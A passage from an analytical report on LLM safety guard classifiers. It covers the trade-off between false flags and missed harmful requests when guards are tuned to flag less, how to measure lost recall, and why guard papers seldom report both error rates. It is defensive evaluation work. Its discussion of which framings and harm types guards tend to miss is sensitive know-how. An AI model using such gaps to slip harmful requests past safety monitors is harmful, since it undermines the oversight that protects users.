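The first rise is tiny in percentage points, but views of such content grew by roughly 30% to 50% as a share of all views. Meta said the second-quarter increase came from its own effort to make fewer mistakes, and it took steps to reverse the increase. This is the most direct admission by any company discussed here that flagging less let more harm through.

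The later figures are harder to use because new labelling can raise measured prevalence even when what people see does not change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) described one such rise before the thresholds changed. But measured prevalence fell at the end of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to adjusted detection. This suggests that some of the loss was recoverable.

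Better detectors also seem to have helped. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Precision across all Facebook removals was about 91% by then, so Meta apparently caught more nudity without making more mistakes overall.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the thresholds from these reports, because Meta made other changes at the same time. It dropped some rules on immigration and gender, switched off some automated systems, added layers of review and began waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations. The rule changes matter most for hateful conduct, because posts that Meta now permits no longer count as misses.

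Missing a harmful social-media post is also probably less serious for Meta than missing a harmful request is for a chatbot company. Other users can see the post and report it, so Meta can still remove it before many people have seen it. When a guard misses a harmful request to a chatbot, usually only the person who wanted the answer sees it.

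## How the loss is measured and why both error rates are seldom reported

To measure lost recall, an evaluator has to test the same guard before and after the change meant to make it flag less. Most published evaluations test many guards once each, so readers can see which guard misses more but not how much recall a developer gave up for fewer false flags. A fair number of recent papers report both error rates, but seldom for both versions of a guard. We found none that reports both rates for harmful and harmless requests in the same fictional, educational or professional framing.

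### What a sound measurement needs

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, come close to a full before-and-after test. They tuned Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts and published recall and FPR for the original guard and the tuned one. FPR fell from 2.6% to 0.2% while recall rose from 56% to 94%, so the tuning as a whole had no recall cost on their test set. But they also varied the training data, and there the two errors moved in opposite directions. With 532 harmless and 133 harmful test prompts, the published rates convert into counts:

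| Training data | False flags | Misses | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts | 9 | 3 | 97.7% | 0.956 |
| Equal numbers, with added harmful variants of safe prompts | 5 | 5 | 96.2% | 0.962 |
| Natural mix, 7% unsafe | 1 | 8 | 94.0% | 0.965 |

F1 rises at each step while misses increase from three to eight, so a reader who saw only the F1 scores would think the guard had simply improved.

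The misses are also too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the first and last rows. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 6% in the first row and from about 3% to 12% in the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 75%, an evaluator needs roughly 1,100 harmful prompts for each version of the guard. Running the same prompts through both versions reduces this to about 470 if 10% of them lose their flag and 5% gain one. An evaluator who wants separate results for fiction, teaching and professional work needs that many prompts in each framing.

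Everything except the change under test has to stay fixed, including the wording of the guard's instructions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked general chat models to choose between A (flag) and B (do not flag), then swapped the letters. On prompts from WildGuard's data, the swap cut Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate from 25% to 6% and raised its miss rate from 12% to 30%. Most guards have a fixed answer format, but a guard that reads its policy at run time could well be sensitive to such details. A developer who adds an exemption for fiction and changes the answer format in the same edit might blame the exemption for a loss of recall that the format change caused.

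The evaluator needs recall at two thresholds. Recall at the shipped threshold shows how many harmful requests the guard will catch in deployment. Recall at a matched FPR shows whether the guard has become worse at separating harmful from harmless text. Karne, and Mishra and colleagues, both used this second measure to compare monitors. Suppose retraining lowers a guard's FPR from 4% to 1% and its recall from 80% to 65% at the shipped threshold. If lowering the threshold returns the guard to 4% and 80%, then at that point on the curve the retraining did nothing that a higher threshold couldn't have done. If recall at 4% FPR only recovers to 70%, the guard has lost ten points of recall, which the developer can recover only by accepting more false flags than before retraining.

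Guards that rank prompts about equally well can perform very differently at a fixed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, on XSTest. The smallest and the largest both had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.83, so by that measure they ranked the prompts about equally well. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the smallest had an F1 of 0.71 and the largest 0.41. An evaluator who saw only the F1 scores would probably conclude that the largest guard was much worse at recognising harm, when most of the difference came from where its scores lay relative to the threshold.

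The choice of harmless prompts for matching the false positive rate (FPR) affects the result, which changed when Karne switched from WildChat to LMSYS. An evaluator can match the FPR on only one set of prompts at a time, so ordinary traffic is the natural choice, with the FPR on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones reported alongside it.

Tests should include both harmful and harmless items in the same framing, such as fiction, because a useless guard can score perfectly on either kind alone. Flagging all fiction gives perfect recall on harmful stories, and passing all of it gives an FPR of zero on harmless ones. Lek and colleagues' results include a guard close to the second case. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of the harmless but alarming prompts in PHTest, the best figure among 13 guards, but its average F1 on the six test sets with both kinds of item was 0.36, the second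 worst.

Test items also have to come from sources that did not supply the training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports results for versions of a guard called LR-Guard trained on different public datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 15% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat's test set and 37% of those in WildGuard's. Its false positive rate was also higher on WildGuard's test set, at 6.6% compared with 1.4% on ToxicChat's, so the higher miss rate was not a trade-off for fewer false flags. Chu and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same pool as their training data, which is one reason to expect TWGuard to have lower recall on prompts from other sources.

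Some evaluators will also want recall on the requests that the chat model would answer, which means somebody also has to decide what counts as an answer. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of twelve replies to harmful prompts that the monitor Latent Guard had flagged. A phrase-matching test had counted all twelve as answers, but two were refusals that used phrases missing from the test's list, about half were hedged or sanitised, and only three or four complied outright.

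### Two comparisons that show both errors

Hu's *Safety-Flag* puts seven public benchmarks into one format, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. The even split stops a model from scoring well by flagging everything. When testing four dedicated guards, Hu left out the benchmark on everyday moral judgements because content-safety guards aren't built for it. The first two columns of figures below are Hu's averages over the other six benchmarks. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical service that receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful.

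| Guard | FPR | Miss rate | False flags per 1,000 requests | Misses per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 46 | 17 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 36 | 25 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 124 | 5 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 178 | 8 |

Hu combines the two errors into an expected cost,

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of requests that are harmful and λ is how many false flags one miss is worth. On the invented service, ShieldGemma has the lowest cost if a miss and a false flag count equally, even though it misses half of the harmful requests. WildGuard overtakes Llama Guard 3 once a miss counts for about seven false flags. Hu found the same pattern among general chat models. With equal weights and at most 5% harmful content, the cheapest of them was OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items. (Real traffic has fewer confusing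 harmless requests than these benchmarks, so the false-flag counts are too high for most services.)

Hu warns that dedicated guards can miss much more outside the harms their documentation covers. ShieldGemma's policy has four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with fourteen. Much of its 50% miss rate therefore reflects a narrower policy rather than poor detection of the harms it covers. Evaluators can easily make a similar mistake when they test a guard before and after a change. If a developer exempts fiction but the test labels still count some of it as harmful, the resulting misses come from a policy decision, and the evaluator should report them separately from misses on requests the guard should still flag.

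WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage here because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. WildGuard's 11% miss rate is much less impressive given that it missed 46% of indirect requests in Karne's test.

*Safety-Flag* doesn't match the guards' FPRs, separate framings or test a guard before and after tuning. However, Hu released every verdict and confidence score, so other researchers can compute recall at a matched FPR. They would have only about 600 harmless items, so a 1% FPR would depend on about six of them.

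Artificial Analysis ran its comparison with NVIDIA on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guards. It reports average F1 first, then plots recall against specificity to show whether each guard tends to miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. On that basis, it advises that consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses, while clinical tools and child-safety systems should accept more false flags.

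The plot has one point for each guard or operating mode, because Artificial Analysis reduced every output to safe or unsafe. A guard with high specificity and low recall may be poor at detecting harm, or it may be a good guard with a high threshold, and a single point doesn't show which. The guards also ran under different policies. Artificial Analysis wrote the instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, all of which exempt harmless fiction and education, while Llama Guard and WildGuard used their developers' own policies. Rerunning the first three without the exemption would have directly measured how much recall the exemption loses, on thousands of prompts, and would have required only an edit to the instructions.

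### How often both rates appear

To test the claim that papers rarely report both error rates together, we checked ten guard papers and benchmarks, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. We have not yet described three of them.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranks 14 guards by recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first with 84%. The paper doesn't give this guard's false positive rate (FPR), but its precision implies that it flagged about 46% of the harmless items. Counting "controversial" verdicts as safe lowers its recall by 37 points to 47%, and its implied FPR by about 39 points to about 7%. The paper discusses the loss of recall but never states the drop in FPR. FPRs for the other guards are hard to work out because the paper's figures can conflict. Llama Guard's precision and recall imply an FPR of 11%, while the chart of its errors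 implies 27%.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, the guard used as LR-Guard's teacher. *CircleGuardBench* is a benchmark from White Circle, a company that also develops guards.

| Work | Main figure | FPR and recall at one threshold? | Before and after a change that lowers the FPR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Recall at 1% FPR | Yes | Yes |
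| Chu and colleagues | F1 and FPR | Yes | Yes |
| Hu | F1, with both error rates | Yes | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Average F1 | Yes, in a chart | No |
| Islam and colleagues, LR-Guard | F1 | Yes, in appendices | No |
| Islam and colleagues, ARBITER | F1 | Yes, in appendices | No |
| Harsh and colleagues | Recall | Recall and precision | One switch, as recall and precision |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | F1 | No, only plots of precision and recall on four datasets | F1 in each mode |
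| Lek and colleagues | F1 and area under the precision-recall curve | FPR only, on a separate harmless set | No |
| *CircleGuardBench* | One composite score | No | No |

Six of the ten works report both error rates, but we picked works that bear on measurement, so the share among all guard papers is probably lower. Two of the six put the rates in appendices, and three lead with F1 alone. Only three of the ten let a reader work out both error rates before and after a change that made a guard flag less.

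The larger gap in reporting concerns how requests are framed. Karne reports both error rates for indirect wording, and Islam and colleagues report both for the mixed jailbreak disguises in WildJailbreak, but we found no source that reports both for requests framed as fiction, teaching or professional work. We left Anthropic's announcements about Fable's guards out of the count. They are even weaker evidence, since none gives recall before and after the change.

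### Why one error goes missing

The custom of leading with F1 is well documented, both in the table and in Hu's remark that most evaluations still report aggregate accuracy on single benchmarks. A single number makes guards easy to rank. *CircleGuardBench* multiplies several F1 scores together, then adjusts the product for moderation errors and running time. Even a perfect guard scores at most 0.7 if it is slow enough, so a low score can come from misses, false flags or slow hardware. Custom can't be the whole explanation, though. Computing F1 requires counting both kinds of error, so authors who publish it already have what they need to report FPR and recall. We suspect that page limits and habit explain most of these omissions, but no author says so.

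Separate test sets for the two errors are also well documented. HarmBench has only harmful prompts and PHTest only harmless ones, so a paper can report on each without connecting them. Even when both rates are available, the name of a benchmark can steer attention to one. Islam and colleagues compared LR-Guard with ARBITER on a jailbreak benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark, each of which has both kinds of prompt. These are the error counts that their rates imply:

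| | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, misses among 2,000 harmful prompts | 77 | 66 |
| WildJailbreak, false flags among 210 harmless prompts | About 16 | 19 |
| XSTest, misses among 200 harmful prompts | 6 | 9 |
| XSTest, false flags among 250 harmless prompts | 12 | 10 |

The paper's discussion emphasizes the improved recall and miss rate on WildJailbreak, where the FPR rose, and the improved FPR on XSTest, where the miss rate rose. The appendix tables report both error rates, and all the differences are small enough to be chance, but someone who read only the discussion would think LR-Guard was better on both benchmarks.

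Authors also disagree about which error matters more. Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the critical measure because they consider missed harm the greater risk. Chu and colleagues stress the FPR because they have found, in running guards, that false flags annoy users and add maintenance work. Both positions are reasonable for some services, but a reader whose service has different priorities needs the other measure.

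Many guards give a verdict but no score. Chu and colleagues note this and use the probability of the guard's first word as a score, as Inan and colleagues did for the original Llama Guard. That isn't possible with a hosted guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". The lack of scores explains why ROC curves and recall at a matched FPR are missing, but not why the FPR at the shipped threshold is missing, since an evaluator can count both kinds of error from verdicts alone.

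Misses in live traffic are hard to find because they never reach the review queue. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 80% of those, about one in 5,000 of the requests it passes is a miss, and reviewers sampling at random would have to read about half a million to find 100. Sampling more heavily from requests that score just below the threshold would reduce the work, but it would find few of the misses that the guard scored as clearly safe. The work involved probably keeps companies from publishing live miss rates, though this is an inference. It does not justify withholding recall on a test set.

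The same difficulty affects test sets built from real traffic. Chu and colleagues used two existing moderation services to choose which prompts human annotators would read. The annotators labelled 1,850 prompts safe, but the final data has 16,832 safe prompts, so most of these must have been included because the services gave them low scores. If a harmful request was worded innocently enough to get low scores from both services, it is labelled harmless in the data, and a guard that passes it is scored as correct. Recall measured this way is likely to be too high on disguised requests, which are the ones that matter here.

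Disputed labels are a better excuse for developers who don't report both error rates. Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless items, and many of their harmful ones, from a dataset with machine-generated toxicity scores, and counted an item as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. Raising that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 increased Qwen3Guard's measured recall from 71% to 92%, with no change to the guard. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On the Aegis items, the models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but much less with the published labels (0.68 and 0.61). Twenty-five items are only weak evidence that the Aegis labels are the outliers.

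Benchmarks label fiction differently because their policies differ. *CircleGuardBench* lists creative writing and role-play about crime among its categories of harmful content. Artificial Analysis tells the guards that can read a policy that fiction is safe unless it seeks to enable harm. Flagging a crime story with no such aim would raise a guard's recall under the first policy but count as a false positive under the second.

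The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that the guard has two modes because benchmarks' labels conflict. The report therefore averages the better mode's F1 on each benchmark, and marks which mode it used. For the largest Qwen3Guard, that gives an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts. But a developer has to pick one mode without knowing which benchmark's labels would fit the next prompt. By our arithmetic, strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode alone 86.3, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard in the same table. So the lead over PolyGuard depends on switching modes between benchmarks. Although disagreement over labels is a good reason to report results under more than one policy, it is a poor reason to leave out the FPR and recall under each.

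Commercial and security motives are the least documented. A company that sells a guard gains more from announcing 60% fewer false flags than from adding that recall fell by five points, but we know of no company that has given this as its reason for omitting recall. The security argument has some support, since Hu concedes that results like those in *Safety-Flag* could help an attacker find a guard that under-flags a particular harm. The argument is weak for open guards, because attackers can download and test them. For closed guards, it is a fair reason to withhold the prompts that got through, and perhaps the miss rate for each framing. It is a much weaker reason to withhold overall recall before and after a change, because those figures would barely help an attacker choose what to try.
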